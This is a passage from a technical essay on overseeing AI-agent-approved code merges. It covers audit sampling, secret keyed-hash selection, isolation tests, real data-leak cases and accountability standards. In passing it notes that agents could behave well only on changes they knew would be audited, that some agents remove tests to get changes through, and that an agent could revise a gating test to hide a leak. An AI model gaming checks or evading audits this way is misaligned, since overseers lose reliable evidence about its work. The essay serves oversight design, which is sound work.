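If the firm only wanted the most precise estimate of total defects, and every audit cost the same, it would use Neyman allocation. This gives each tier a share of the audits proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of changes in the tier, p is their defect rate and the square root measures how much they vary. With the defect rates from the example, 254 of the 300 audits would go to the low tier, 41 to the moderate and only 5 to the sensitive. The table compares this allocation with the other designs, assuming that the estimated defect rates are correct and that four sensitive changes are defective.

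| Design | Audits (low / moderate / sensitive) | Standard error of the total | Chance of seeing a sensitive defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted | 90 / 135 / 75 | about 100 | over 99% |
| Uniform | 270 / 27 / 3 | about 65 | about 11% |
| Neyman | 254 / 41 / 5 | about 63 | about 19% |

The uniform sample estimates the total almost as well as the best possible design, but it would usually miss every defect in the sensitive code. The risk-weighted sample almost always finds at least one of them, but its estimate of the total is much less precise.

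If the firm only wanted to prevent harm, it would audit the changes with the highest expected loss. Suppose a typical defect costs $500 in the low tier, $10,000 in the moderate tier and $500,000 in the sensitive tier. Multiplying by the defect rates gives an expected loss of about $6 per low-risk change, $300 per moderate change and $20,000 per sensitive change. The firm would then audit all 100 sensitive changes, use the other 200 audits on moderate changes and skip the low tier, where each audit costs $60 but prevents an average loss of at most about $6.

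But these figures assume that the tiers are correct. If one of the 9,000 low-risk changes were a data leak that would cost $5 million, the expected loss per low-risk change would be more than $550. The firm can only learn whether this happens by auditing some low-risk changes. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum number of random audits for each tier, then assign the rest where the expected loss is highest. The minimum depends on how high a defect rate the firm is willing to miss. By the 3/n rule, even if 90 audits find no defects, the defect rate could still be as high as about 3.3%, or 300 defects a week in a tier of 9,000. A firm that finds this unacceptable needs to audit more low-risk changes or collect data for more weeks.

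A firm prepared to read 75 of 100 sensitive-tier changes after they merge could spend another $1,500 a week to read all 100 before they merge, which would stop the defects from reaching customers. Auditing afterwards only makes sense if waiting for a reviewer is very expensive, or if the firm is testing whether agents could take over that tier.

### When auditors miss defects too

An auditor can overlook a bug just as an ordinary reviewer can. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this kind of risk, which the FRC calls non-sampling risk and defines as the chance of a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to the sample.

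It may be large for agent-written code. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* cites a January 2026 study, "More Code, Less Reuse", which found that agent-written changes contain more redundancy and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) than human-written ones, yet reviewers feel better about approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes tests of whether a classifier can safely replace people clicking through permission prompts, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. The classifier did at least as well as manual review on every measure. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people approving commands mid-task are much more hurried than people auditing merged code. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a person's verdict as the correct answer when grading the agent.

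If auditors catch only a share s of the defects in the changes they read, the firm can correct its estimate by dividing by s. The estimate of 131 defects rises to 187 if s is 70%, and to 436 if s is 30%, the reviewers' share in the earlier examples. Missed defects also reduce the chance that an audit at sampling rate r finds at least one of k defects, to 1 − (1 − rs)^k. For ten low-tier defects and a 1% sampling rate, that chance is 10% if auditors catch every defect they read and 3% if they catch 30%.

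The firm can measure s by planting known faults among the changes auditors review, but a small test gives only a rough figure. If auditors caught 12 of 40 planted faults, s could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, and the corrected estimate could range from about 290 to 730, before allowing for chance variation in the audit sample. If auditors spot some kinds of defect more reliably than others, each tier needs its own s.

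Having two auditors read the same changes independently also helps estimate how many defects both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 defects, the second finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The first auditor found 12 of the second's 18, which suggests a catch rate of about 67%. Dividing 20 by that rate gives an estimated 30 defects in total. The auditors found 26 between them, so they missed about four. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If the two auditors tend to miss the same defects, the true total will be higher than 30.

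False alarms inflate the estimate, especially when the sampling rate is low. If auditors wrongly flag 1% of sound changes, 90 low-tier audits a week will produce about one false finding, which the estimator would scale up to 100 nonexistent defects. Before a finding enters the calculation, someone other than the auditor should confirm it, ideally with a test that fails because of the defect.

### Drawing and reading the sample

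Neither the approving agent nor the author should be able to tell which changes people will audit. Auditing every hundredth merge is a poor method because they could predict the next audit by counting merges. A fixed interval can also coincide with a pattern in the work. Ciferi gives the example of an auditor who picks every tenth invoice when every tenth invoice is a month-end adjustment. In a repository, the equivalent might be a nightly script that always merges its changes in the same order.

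One practical alternative is a keyed hash. After each merge, a program combines the commit's identifier with a secret key to compute a number between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. If the number is below the tier's sampling rate, a person audits the change. Someone with the key can repeat the calculation months later to check that nobody skipped a selected change. Agents must not have access to the key, or to the log field that records the draw until they have made their decision, because an agent that knew which changes would be audited could be careful only with those. The program should take its list of merges from the hosting platform, because a change missing from the approval log would otherwise have no chance of being audited.

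*Comprehension Audits* also suggests telling people that their work has been chosen only once the auditors have prepared, and holding the meeting too soon afterwards for them to cram. New auditors should rotate in over time, and none should examine work that they contributed to or supervised. For code, this rule should exclude the engineer who asked an agent for the change and anyone who helped write the agent's instructions.

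The sooner an audit happens, the more harm it can prevent. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, code for the company's customer-service software takes an average of 12 minutes to go from merge to production, so even an audit the same afternoon examines code that is already live. Auditors should therefore read sensitive changes within hours, while the low-tier sample, whose main purpose is measurement, can wait for a weekly session. Waiting also gives defects time to show up as complaints or reverts. Auditors should record their verdict before they look at that evidence, because a bug is easier to find when they already know the change caused an outage.

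Auditors shouldn't see the agent's reasons before they judge a change, just as reviewers in a shadow-mode trial shouldn't see its verdict before they decide. It is better for auditors to start from the diff and the change's stated purpose, record a verdict, and then open the approval record. If they disagree with the agent, they can then see whether it overlooked the problem or noticed it and dismissed it.

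Rewind's results show how hard agreement is to interpret without these precautions. North reports that in the bot's first two weeks, people who reviewed changes it had approved agreed with it about 99% of the time. The company had required only 90% before letting it approve changes alone. But the bot posts its verdict on the pull request, where reviewers can read it. North also doesn't say whether, once the bot began approving alone, the company chose at random which of those changes people would review too. The 99% could understate how often people would agree with the bot across all its approvals if engineers asked for a second opinion on changes that worried them, or overstate it if they mostly glanced at easy ones.

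### What companies say they do

Published sampling rates are hard to find. Clinton says that people at Anthropic review a risk-weighted sample of automated approvals, and later that the company samples "a percentage" of all of them, but he gives no percentage and no results. He evidently regards the audits as more than a formality, because he lists unsampled decisions among the failures that would degrade the whole system. An outsider can't tell whether the company reads one low-risk change in ten or one in ten thousand, and under the detection formula, the chance of finding a problem depends heavily on that rate.

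Meta comes closest to a published audit rate, because it requires a review after merging for every change in one group of human-written changes and for none in another. Adams and colleagues explain that if a change passes a first set of checks, its author can merge it immediately and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, Meta drops the later review. This is efficient for catching defects, but if nobody samples the changes that skip review, Meta has to rely on reverts and incidents to learn about mistakes in them. For changes written by bots, Meta inserts a delay between approval and merging, during which a person can still reject the change. This is safer than an audit after release, but the delay only helps if somebody uses it to read the code.

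Rewind's formal quarterly review compares revert rates for changes approved by people and by the bot, checks for incidents linked to the bot, and samples the bot's comments to see whether its judgement is drifting. Reading comments takes less effort than auditing code, but it can't reveal a bug that the bot missed. Every week, an engineering manager or technical lead also spends about half an hour on a digest of engineers' reactions to the bot's comments. Those reactions mostly expose false alarms.

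Other published accounts don't mention a routine sample. Intercom labels and logs every AI-approved change, lets any engineer request a human review and expects whoever ships a change to watch it in production. According to Stark, a person at Ona merges every change that the agent approves. Both arrangements involve a person in each change, but neither requires anyone to read the code again for problems the agent missed. The firms may do more than they publish. A useful disclosure would give the number of approvals and audits in each tier, the confirmed defects, and how many planted faults the auditors caught. Publishing the audit rates would do little harm as long as the firms kept secret which changes would be audited.

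### What a finding sets off

tianpan.co's other complaint about reviewing a flat 10% is that the policy doesn't say what to do when the sample contains defects. Manufacturers solve this with acceptance sampling. They divide their output into lots, batches of similar items that they judge together, and decide in advance how many defects in the sample will condemn the lot. A lot of code might be one week's dependency updates from a single workflow. Suppose the firm audits 90 changes from a large lot and accepts the lot if it finds no more than one defect. It will accept a lot with a 1% defect rate about 77% of the time, and a lot with a 5% rate about 6% of the time. Since the code has already merged, rejecting the lot means reading the rest of it and sending that workflow's new changes to people until someone has found the cause.

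This kind of limit suits minor defects. If one low-tier finding a week is normal, four or more would occur by chance in about one week in fifty, so four is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. A single finding should trigger one if the defect could expose customers' data.

Suppose the low-tier defect in the example is a change that an agent described as tidying column names in an exported report. The change also added customers' email addresses to the report, which partner companies can download. The firm first reverts the change or switches off the export, then checks the access logs to see whether anyone downloaded the report.

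Next, the firm looks for similar changes. The estimate suggests about 100 low-tier defects, though some may not be leaks. Engineers can search the approval log for other changes that the same rule placed in the low tier, and an agent can check whether each one added a field to something that outsiders receive. Agents make this much less work than it used to be. Clinton says that Claude can now complete in days the kind of company-wide code migration that once required a security chief to beg every department for engineering time.

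If the search finds twelve more leaks, the firm should fix them but not add them to the estimate. The engineers found these leaks through a deliberate search, not random sampling, so the leaks have no selection probability to divide by. The random sample also already represents them, so counting them again would raise the agent's estimated error rate whenever the firm searched harder.

The firm also has to make the mistake less likely to recur. When Anthropic discovers a new class of bug, it updates CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude reads when it writes code. Anthropic's training page has a slightly stricter rule, which is to add a correction when a review flags the same mistake for the second time. Waiting for a repeat is reasonable when an agent reviews every change, because a common mistake will soon recur. It is a bad rule for audits that sample 1% of changes, because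 a second example may take months to turn up.

Rewind's engineers can suppress a type of reviewer warning that they consider noise, but the suppression expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. If an audit finds a defect that a suppressed warning would have caught, the firm should restore the warning immediately.

If the change was in the wrong tier, the firm should correct the rule that put it there, so that any change to the contents of an export counts as at least moderate risk. This raises the sampling rate for such changes from 1% to 15%. It also changes what the tiers contain, so the next low-tier estimate won't be directly comparable with the last one.

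Instructions and tier rules still depend on a model or a person recognizing the next leak. For a rule as definite as "partner exports never contain email addresses", the firm can write an automated test that generates an export and fails if it contains an email address. The test runs on all 10,000 changes a week, including the 9,700 that no auditor will read.

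## Testing that one user can never read another user's data

The rule that partner exports never contain email addresses is an invariant because it must hold after every change. Testing an invariant differs from testing a feature. A feature test for the invoice download would log in as a customer, click the button and check that the right PDF arrives. The test would pass even if the code never checks whose invoice it is sending, and a reviewer who starts from the author's description of the change can easily overlook the missing check.

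The same invariant test runs however a change is described, whether an agent rewords a button, updates a library or speeds up a cache, and it should fail if the change lets one customer read another's invoice. It can catch harm that neither the author nor the reviewer considered, but somebody has to state the rule beforehand, precisely enough for a program to check it.

### What "never" rules out

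The simplest version of per-user data isolation is an access rule. User A may read record r only if

owner(r) = A, or r's owner has given A permission to read it

A similar rule covers changing and deleting records. Software can follow both rules and still reveal information about another user's data. Suppose A tries to create invoice number 1047 and gets the reply "already in use". A learns that another customer has an invoice 1047 without having read it. A search page that hides B's invoices but still shows "3 matches" is worse, because A can search for one company name after another and learn which ones B does business with.

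Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a stronger condition called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, explains that one security domain is noninterfering with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. In symbols, let w be a sequence of actions by all users, w′ the same sequence without B's actions, and out_A everything that A observes. B doesn't interfere with A if

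out_A(w) = out_A(w′) for every w

Requiring that nothing B does can affect what A sees is too strict for most products, since B may want to send A a message. A more useful test for private data compares two runs that differ only in what B has stored privately. If A can see any difference between the runs, some of B's private information has leaked.

It is hard to completely prevent one user's data from affecting another user, because a customer with enormous private files may slow the service down for everyone else. A firm has to list the influences it accepts, such as small differences in speed, and test for the others. The rule that one user can't read another's records is the better place to start, because breaking it usually means a serious leak. Comparing two runs that differ only in one user's data is most useful for searches, statistics and AI-written summaries, where that data can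 reach another user in a form that doesn't look like the original record.

### A test with two accounts

The basic test for the billing service needs two new accounts, A and B, that belong to different companies and share nothing. The test logs in as B and creates an invoice with a long random string, the mark, in every text field. It then tries to reach the invoice as A:

| Route | What the test does as A | A fault it can expose |
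|---|---|---|
| Direct address | Opens the web address of B's invoice | The code doesn't check who owns the invoice |
| List | Opens A's own list of invoices | The query doesn't filter by customer |
| Search | Searches for the mark | The search index mixes customers' records |
| Export | Requests an export that includes B's invoice number | Only the web page checks permissions, not the export code |
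| Cache | Opens the address just after B has opened it | The cache stores pages by address and ignores who is asking |
| Background job | Schedules a report and opens the finished file | The job runs with access to every customer's data |

The test passes only if the service refuses every direct request for B's invoice and the mark appears nowhere in what A receives. The second condition is needed because the service can refuse a request and still quote the invoice in the error message. The test also has to open PDFs and compressed files before searching them, since the mark may not be readable in the raw file.

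The test should confirm that B can find the invoice by each route before trying that route as A. Otherwise it might pass only because the search index hasn't updated or because exports are broken for everyone. It should also try to edit and delete the invoice as A, then log in as B to check that nothing has changed. Once the test works for one pair of accounts, the firm can repeat it for other people who shouldn't have access, such as a former employee of B's company or someone who isn't logged in.

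Marks can also reveal leaks through routes that nobody thought to test. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI providers between July and November 2026, containing unique fake passwords, keys and links that no legitimate system would use. Someone tried to use marks from at least three providers to get into Dragos's test systems, and one of the links turned up in a company's internal chat in China. A firm could keep a few marked accounts in its live service and set an alert for when those marks appear in other customers' traffic.

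### Leaks that a simple test would miss

The two-account test makes one request at a time on a system that is working normally. Several documented leaks happened only under other conditions.

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations. cside, a security vendor, traces the leak to a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests to Redis, a fast data store, and triggered a bug in the library OpenAI used to connect to it. When a program cancels a request it has already sent, the reply can still arrive and wait in the connection, where the next user's request picks it up. Checking permissions wouldn't have prevented the leak, because that next user had asked only for their own data. To reproduce it, a test has to cancel one user's request partway through and then reuse the connection for another user.

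Lloyds Banking Group leaked customers' transactions on 12 March 2026 after an overnight change introduced a defect in the code behind its apps, according to the bank's explanation quoted in Computer Weekly's *Lloyds admits coding fault exposed customer transactions*. Customers who asked for their transactions within "small fractions of a second" of each other could see one another's. The fault lasted from 03:28 to 08:08, according to TechRadar's *Lloyds admits nearly half a million banking customers affected by account glitch*.

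Lloyds later said that 446,915 app users were affected, of whom 107,937 had clicked on other people's transactions. LBC's *Lloyds reveals another 80,500 may have been impacted by IT glitch* reports that another 80,508 joint account holders may have had their details exposed without logging in.

A test that logs in first as B and then as A would never have found this fault. The test has to send requests from both accounts at the same moment, and do so many times. If one in 10,000 simultaneous pairs of requests leaks data, 100 pairs have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, while 30,000 pairs have a 95% chance. At 200 pairs a second, 30,000 would take two and a half minutes.

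Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 responses from GLM-5.3, a language model on Cloudflare's Workers AI service, contained text from other customers' requests. The leak depended on the length of the request. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source program running the model.

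Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains how the leak happened. Cloudflare had configured the model for prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens (pieces of words), but the memory for processing them held only 681,280. The company knew this and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang did reject them, but it internally replaced each one with a one-token placeholder and continued processing. One group of machines wrote a single page of memory, and a second group read all the pages reserved for the full prompt, including data left over from other customers' requests. The customer received a fluent answer and, as Baba Aissa (2026) points out in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, no error message.

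Cloudflare's tests had checked status codes and speed but not the content of the answers. An isolation test would have needed to send marked prompts as B, then an overlong prompt as A. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, but as nonsense output rather than a data leak. Marked prompts would have made it much easier to recognize the nonsense as somebody else's data. Searching for the exact mark isn't completely reliable, though, because a language model may repeat only part of it or paraphrase the text around it.

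In September, Cloudflare (2026) also disclosed a flaw in Containers, a service that runs customers' programs on shared servers. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) explains that customers could read data left by other accounts' deleted containers. A test for this must store the mark in B's container, delete the container, start one for A on the same server and search the disk directly for the mark. Outside researchers found both Cloudflare flaws.

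cside argues that such leaks almost always come from a small mistake in how software reuses something shared, which heavy load or an unusual event like a cancelled request then exposes. These four cases fit that description, although a leak at a famous company is more likely to make the news than a missing permission check at a small one. They also show why it isn't enough to protect the login and permission code. A firm should run isolation tests under load when someone changes a cache, a connection library or a memory setting, even if the change seems to have nothing to do with privacy.

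### Generated sequences of actions

Some leaks appear only after several actions in a particular order. Suppose B shares an invoice with A, A opens it, B withdraws permission, and A can still open it because the cache kept a copy. Each action works correctly on its own, so a hand-written test would find this leak only if its author thought of that sequence.

A property-based testing tool generates the sequences automatically. An engineer states a property and lists the possible actions, such as creating, sharing, exporting and deleting an invoice. The tool runs random sequences of these actions while a small separate program tracks who has permission to read what. After every action, the tool checks that A can see only what A has permission to read according to that program. When it finds a violation, it removes unnecessary actions until it has a short sequence that still fails.

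Running more sequences raises the chance of finding a leak. Suppose each sequence has ten actions, each picked at random with equal probability from 12 options, and the leak appears whenever those four actions occur in the right order, even with others in between. About 0.7% of sequences would reveal the leak, so a run of 100 would have about a 49% chance of finding it, and a run of 1,000 would almost certainly find it. Engineers can therefore run a small batch on each change and a much larger one overnight.

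AI agents can write these tests too. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent built on Claude Code that works out what properties a piece of Python code should have, writes tests for them and investigates the failures. If it considers a failure a false alarm, it revises the test; otherwise, it writes a bug report. According to the paper, the agent found diverse bugs with few false alarms. This is a good way to find bugs, but an agent shouldn't be free to revise a test that decides whether code can merge, because the revision could hide a real leak.

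*PBT-Bench* (2026) used bugs planted in 40 Python libraries to measure how well agents write property-based tests. A test counted as finding a bug only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. The best agent found 83% of the bugs. Asking for property-based tests changed the results by −8 to +42 percentage points, depending on the model. No model was best on all the hardest bugs, and the 16 original combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5%. A firm that wants agents to write its isolation tests would therefore probably benefit from using more than one model.

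The bugs in these libraries involved things like dates and data formats, not permissions between users. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) covers a wider range of software, including databases and programs that serve language models, such as SGLang. The agent found 14 new developer-confirmed bugs across 77 targets in system software, but only 5 across 240 targets in databases. In the programs that serve language models, 36 of the 44 confirmed bugs were duplicates.

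The study also found that 78% of the properties the agent tested came from documentation. An agent that works this way may never test who can read an export if the documentation doesn't mention it. It could look for the rule in the code, but if the ownership check is missing, it could conclude that anyone may read the export. The study found that 54% of the main checks tested a single outcome, which works for the access rule but not for noninterference, because a noninterference test has to compare two runs. A person should therefore write down who may read what, and agents can then turn those rules into tests.

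### Controls in the database and in staging

A test can only detect a missing permission check, but the database can stop it from causing a leak. With row-level security, each table has a condition that a row must meet before the database returns it, such as `customer_id = current_customer`. If the invoice code requests invoice 1047 without checking the owner, the database returns nothing unless the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer.

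The protection depends on how programs connect to the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these conditions don't apply by default to administrators or to the account that owns the table. A background job that connects through such an account can read everyone's rows. An application also has to specify which customer it is acting for. If it reuses a connection without updating that setting, the database will return the previous customer's rows.

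Row-level security also doesn't cover copies of the data in caches, search indexes or finished exports. It doesn't guarantee noninterference either, since PostgreSQL still rejects a duplicate invoice number when the existing invoice is hidden from the person entering it. The two-account test is therefore still needed. A second test, which takes very little work, can list every table that holds customer data and fail if any table has no row-level security condition or if the application's account can bypass it.

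Static analysis examines code without running it. For example, a rule can flag any function that loads an invoice by number without calling the permission check. Static analysis covers code that the tests never run, but it won't catch a cache returning the wrong page. At Anthropic, these tools post their warnings on pull requests.

Other faults appear only when several services run together. The export service may rely on the billing service to check who owns an invoice, while the billing service relies on the export service to do it. Clinton says that Anthropic looks for such mismatches in staging, a copy of the live system for testing. It has outside experts attack major launches there and scans the running software periodically, and it is introducing continuous AI scans. He argues that this testing should happen as often as the company deploys code, but he gives no figures for what the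 scans have found.

### From the test to a manual review

Clinton doesn't say who does the manual reviews that Anthropic's invariant tests trigger, or whether the change has to wait. The right response depends on what triggered the review:

| Trigger | Who should review | What should happen to the change |
|---|---|---|
| A received B's mark | An owner of the permission code and a security engineer | Block the merge, or revert the change if it has already merged |
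| The change edits the permission code or the isolation tests | A code owner who didn't write or request the change | Block the merge until that person approves |
| The change adds a route that has no isolation test | The team responsible for the data | Block the merge until there is a test, or merge with the route switched off |

A test can fail even when the code is correct. If the firm adds a feature that lets colleagues see each other's invoices, tests that assume they can't will fail. Somebody other than the agent that wrote the feature should then decide whether to change the rule, because changing it would be the easiest way for the agent to get its work merged. The owner of the permission code can judge whether the exception is intended, and the security engineer can check that it is no wider than necessary.

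Changes to permission code may already go to a person because of their risk tier. Changes to the isolation tests, the test accounts and the list of accepted exceptions need the same review. GitHub has warned that some agents remove tests to get a change through, so CI should also run the isolation tests as they were before the change. Otherwise, a pull request could remove both the ownership check and the test for it, and every remaining test would pass.

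A program can find new routes by comparing the addresses the application answers with the addresses the tests cover. This misses data that leaves through scheduled emails, partner feeds and AI assistants that search customers' documents. The firm also needs a list of these other routes, and a rule that any code that sends data outside the company must be on it.

Some isolation tests are too slow to run before every merge. If they run between merging and deployment, as many of Anthropic's tests do, a failure should stop the release. At 30,000 merges a day, about 200 changes would merge during a ten-minute test run. Engineers can find the faulty one by repeatedly testing half of the remaining changes, which takes about eight rounds. This works less well for a leak that appears only occasionally, because a round can pass even when it includes the faulty change. In that case, reverting the whole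 batch is safer than releasing it while the search continues. If the change has already reached customers, the firm also has to find out which users saw whose data.

### The cost of false alarms

At 30,000 merges a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% means 150 needless reviews a day. At $60 each, they would cost $9,000 a day. If each took 20 minutes, they would take 50 hours a day, which is more than six people can do in eight-hour shifts.

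Reviewers would also stop taking the alarms seriously. If three merges a day really broke isolation and the tests caught all three, reviewers would see 153 alarms, only 2% of them real. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per change is hard to achieve. If 2,000 tests run on each change, each test can fail wrongly only about once in 400,000 runs. The best way to reduce false alarms is to separate failures by what the test observed. If a server timed out or the test couldn't create B's account, the result provides no evidence about isolation, and the test can run again automatically. If rerunning cleared 140 of the 150 false alarms, reviewers would see 13 alarms a day, three of them real.

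A passing rerun should never clear a failure in which A received B's mark. A timing fault like the one at Lloyds might appear in only one run in fifty, so the test would pass on the second attempt 98% of the time. If the firm accepted that pass, it would release code that its own test had caught leaking data.

Tests that compare two runs produce more false alarms, because times and random identifiers differ between runs even when nothing has leaked. One remedy is to run the scenario twice with the same private data for B and note which parts of A's results differ. The test can then ignore those parts when B's data changes, but it will miss any leak that appears in them.

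Protected code can require even more reviews. If 1% of merges touch code that handles permissions, people have to review 300 changes a day. The firm can reduce that number by putting its permission checks in one small library instead of spreading them across hundreds of functions. Most engineers would then use the checks without editing them.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Isolation tests that always pass may not be checking anything. To find out, the firm can plant faults, as it does when it tests a reviewing agent. Here a program can do this much more systematically by removing the ownership check from one route, running the tests, restoring the check and moving on to the next route.

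If the service has 400 routes and the tests detect the missing check on 388 of them, the engineers know exactly which 12 the tests missed. There is no sampling error because the program has tried every route. But this covers only one kind of fault. The firm should also switch off each table's row-level security, make the cache ignore which user made the request, and delay replies so that they reach the wrong request. *PBT-Bench*, which had models propose bugs and kept ones that the libraries' own tests missed, suggests a source of less obvious faults.

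Passing all of these tests wouldn't prove that A can never read B's data. The tests run a limited number of sequences, and a timing fault that affects one pair of requests in a million would have about a 3% chance of appearing in 30,000 pairs. A busy service could have millions of such pairs on its first day. The test system may also differ from the live one. For example, if the test servers never run out of memory, the tests won't cover faults that occur only when the live servers run out.

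A mathematical proof can cover every possible sequence, and SRI says that noninterference has successfully provided the foundations for such proof methods in military systems. But a proof applies only to the parts of the system it describes. A proof about an application's permission rules would have missed the leftover data on Cloudflare's disks, because that leak didn't go through the application. Most firms can only make leaks less likely and try to notice them quickly.

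### Other invariants

In double-entry bookkeeping, every payment subtracts from one account what it adds to another, so all the entries must sum to zero. A test can generate random payments, refunds and interrupted transfers, then check that the entries still sum to zero. This catches money that leaves one account without arriving in another. It doesn't catch a refund that the firm pays twice, because each copy balances. Catching the duplicate requires a second rule that refunds on an invoice never exceed what the customer paid.

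Another invariant is that deleted data stays deleted. The test stores a marked record, deletes the account, waits for the promised deletion period to end, and then searches everywhere the firm keeps data, including search indexes and old exports. Since the period may be 30 days, this test can't block a merge. It can run continuously with new accounts, and a failure should be reported to the people responsible for storage, who must work out which of a month's changes caused it.

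## Accountability and the requirements of outside auditors

In the invented late-fee case, the approval log showed which rule had let the faulty change through, but not who should be held accountable for the change. One agent wrote it and another approved it. Dana Whitlock, the support engineer who requested it, never saw the code.

### "You land it, you own it"

The Claude Code team's norm for accountability is "You land it, you own it." According to @IT, whoever merges a small or medium-sized change usually fixes it if something goes wrong. The author and an engineer on a weekly on-call rota also watch for reverts and incidents. In incident reviews, the team asks which layer of checks should have caught the problem and examines the whole system rather than looking for a person to blame. Owning a change therefore mostly means repairing it if it fails, and the owner doesn't have to vouch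 for every line beforehand.

Intercom expects whoever ships a change to watch it in production and holds that person accountable for the outcome, even if an agent approved the change. An engineer who ships twenty agent-written changes a day and watches each for 15 minutes would spend five hours watching, unless she follows several at once.

The norm also works only if a person landed the change. Clinton says that an internal version of Claude Tag merges more than half of Anthropic's code, while engineers direct the work and own "final approval". If an agent merges a change that another agent approved, the owner isn't obvious. Rewind avoids this problem by requiring a person to click the merge button on every agent-written change, and North says that this person becomes "the accountable shipping engineer". A firm could instead make the requester the owner, but a requester like Dana can't repair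 a date function that several services share. The team that owns the code is a better choice, as long as it knows about the arrangement before something breaks.

### Whether anyone can answer for unread code

GitHub tells developers in its advice on reviewing code with Copilot that they are responsible for any code they commit, including AI-generated code, and that this means "understanding what it does". By that standard, nobody at the billing firm could answer for the late-fee change. Staff could apologize to the customer and fix the bug, but nobody could explain why the change had seemed safe, because nobody had judged it.

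It would also be unfair for the firm to tell Dana that she doesn't need to read low-risk changes and then blame her for a fault in one, since she could only have protected herself by ignoring its policy. And a promise to fix things afterwards does little good when the harm, such as a data leak, is permanent.

A person's approval doesn't guarantee that they understood the change either. *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated classifier blocked 89%. In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of the prompts. Merge reviews are less hurried, but many people who approved changes under the old system couldn't have explained them, so the objection applies to them too.

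### Answering for the policy

Wang calls the question "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. Osmani, another of the post's writers, argues in *Own the Outer Loop* that agents now do the work while engineers own the decisions around it, including what to verify and approve. On this view, a person can be accountable for a change no human has read, because they are accountable for the decision to let it merge unread.

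This is more than a change of wording, because people can read and understand a policy. Rule 4 in the late-fee case was one line long. Whoever wrote it could have asked whether a change to a date format might affect anything besides the customer's page. The other failures also trace back to decisions that somebody made or should have made:

| What went wrong | Who can answer for it |
|---|---|
| Rule 4 put a change to a shared function in the low tier | The owner of the tier rules |
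| The author agent could dismiss a finding without changing the code | The team that runs the approving agent |
| No test covered late fees in other time zones | The billing team |
| The fees stayed wrong for five months | Whoever monitors billing errors |

The owner of the tier rules can also answer for a tier's overall defect rate, which no individual engineer can. In the audit example, agents let an estimated 100 low-tier defects through each week. The person who decides what counts as low-risk can influence that figure, but an engineer who landed two of the defective changes cannot.

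At Anthropic, code owners decide which low-risk changes can merge on automated checks alone, so identifiable people are responsible for that decision. @IT reports that the Claude Code team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker that would automatically tighten approval when reverts or incidents rise, and that its engineers want one before they allow more merges without a person. For now, someone has to notice such a rise and act on it.

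Making people accountable for a system can easily leave no one accountable. Honeycomb warns that without blameless incident analysis and follow-up fixes, "the AI did it" becomes the default explanation for every bug. "The process failed" can explain just as little. A firm can reduce this risk by naming an owner for each tier rule, giving each corrective action an owner and a deadline, and showing the audit results to someone who can overrule the rule's owner. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that asking "Who made this change?" is no longer sufficient, because the person asking may want to find the cause of a regression or an expert on the feature. Claude can often answer those questions, but it can't take responsibility for a tier rule.

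Rewind has documented its decisions more thoroughly than most. Before letting its bot approve changes, it listed thirteen possible failures, such as the bot approving malicious code or a model upgrade weakening its judgement. It rated the likelihood and worst credible impact of each, then recorded the safeguards and the remaining risk. North says the remaining risk was low or minimal for all thirteen. Rewind was grading its own system, so the ratings aren't strong evidence of safety. But the company accepted the high-impact risks in writing, so it can't later claim nobody had considered them.

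This reply works best for mistakes the firm can reverse or compensate for. It is much less satisfying for a change to the code that keeps customers' records separate, because the people harmed could reasonably ask why nobody reviewed the change.

### What the standards require

Auditors ask a narrower question, which is whether the firm has suitable controls and follows them. None of the four main standards for software changes says that a person must read each one:

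| Standard | Must a person approve each change? | Must the approver be independent of the author? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Doesn't specify | Not under CC8.1, though a related criterion covers separation of duties |
| Sarbanes-Oxley controls over financial reporting | Doesn't specify, but executives must answer for the controls | No rule for each change, but auditors consider separation of duties |
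| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Code review can be automated, but "authorized parties" must approve the change | Yes, when people do the code review |
| ISO 27001:2022 | Doesn't specify | The firm must separate conflicting duties |

SOC 2 is a report in which an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One of these criteria, CC8.1, covers every stage of a change, including authorization, testing, approval and implementation. It requires approval but doesn't specify who or what must give it. The criteria's guidance on separation of duties lets management use alternative controls where separation isn't practical.

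A company's own description of its controls can be stricter than criterion CC8.1. If the description says that a second engineer approves every change, an agent-approved merge breaks that control, even though CC8.1 would have allowed a different control. The company has to rewrite the control before agents start approving merges. It also needs to record the date of the switch, because a Type II report covers how controls worked over a period of months, while a Type I report covers their design on one date.

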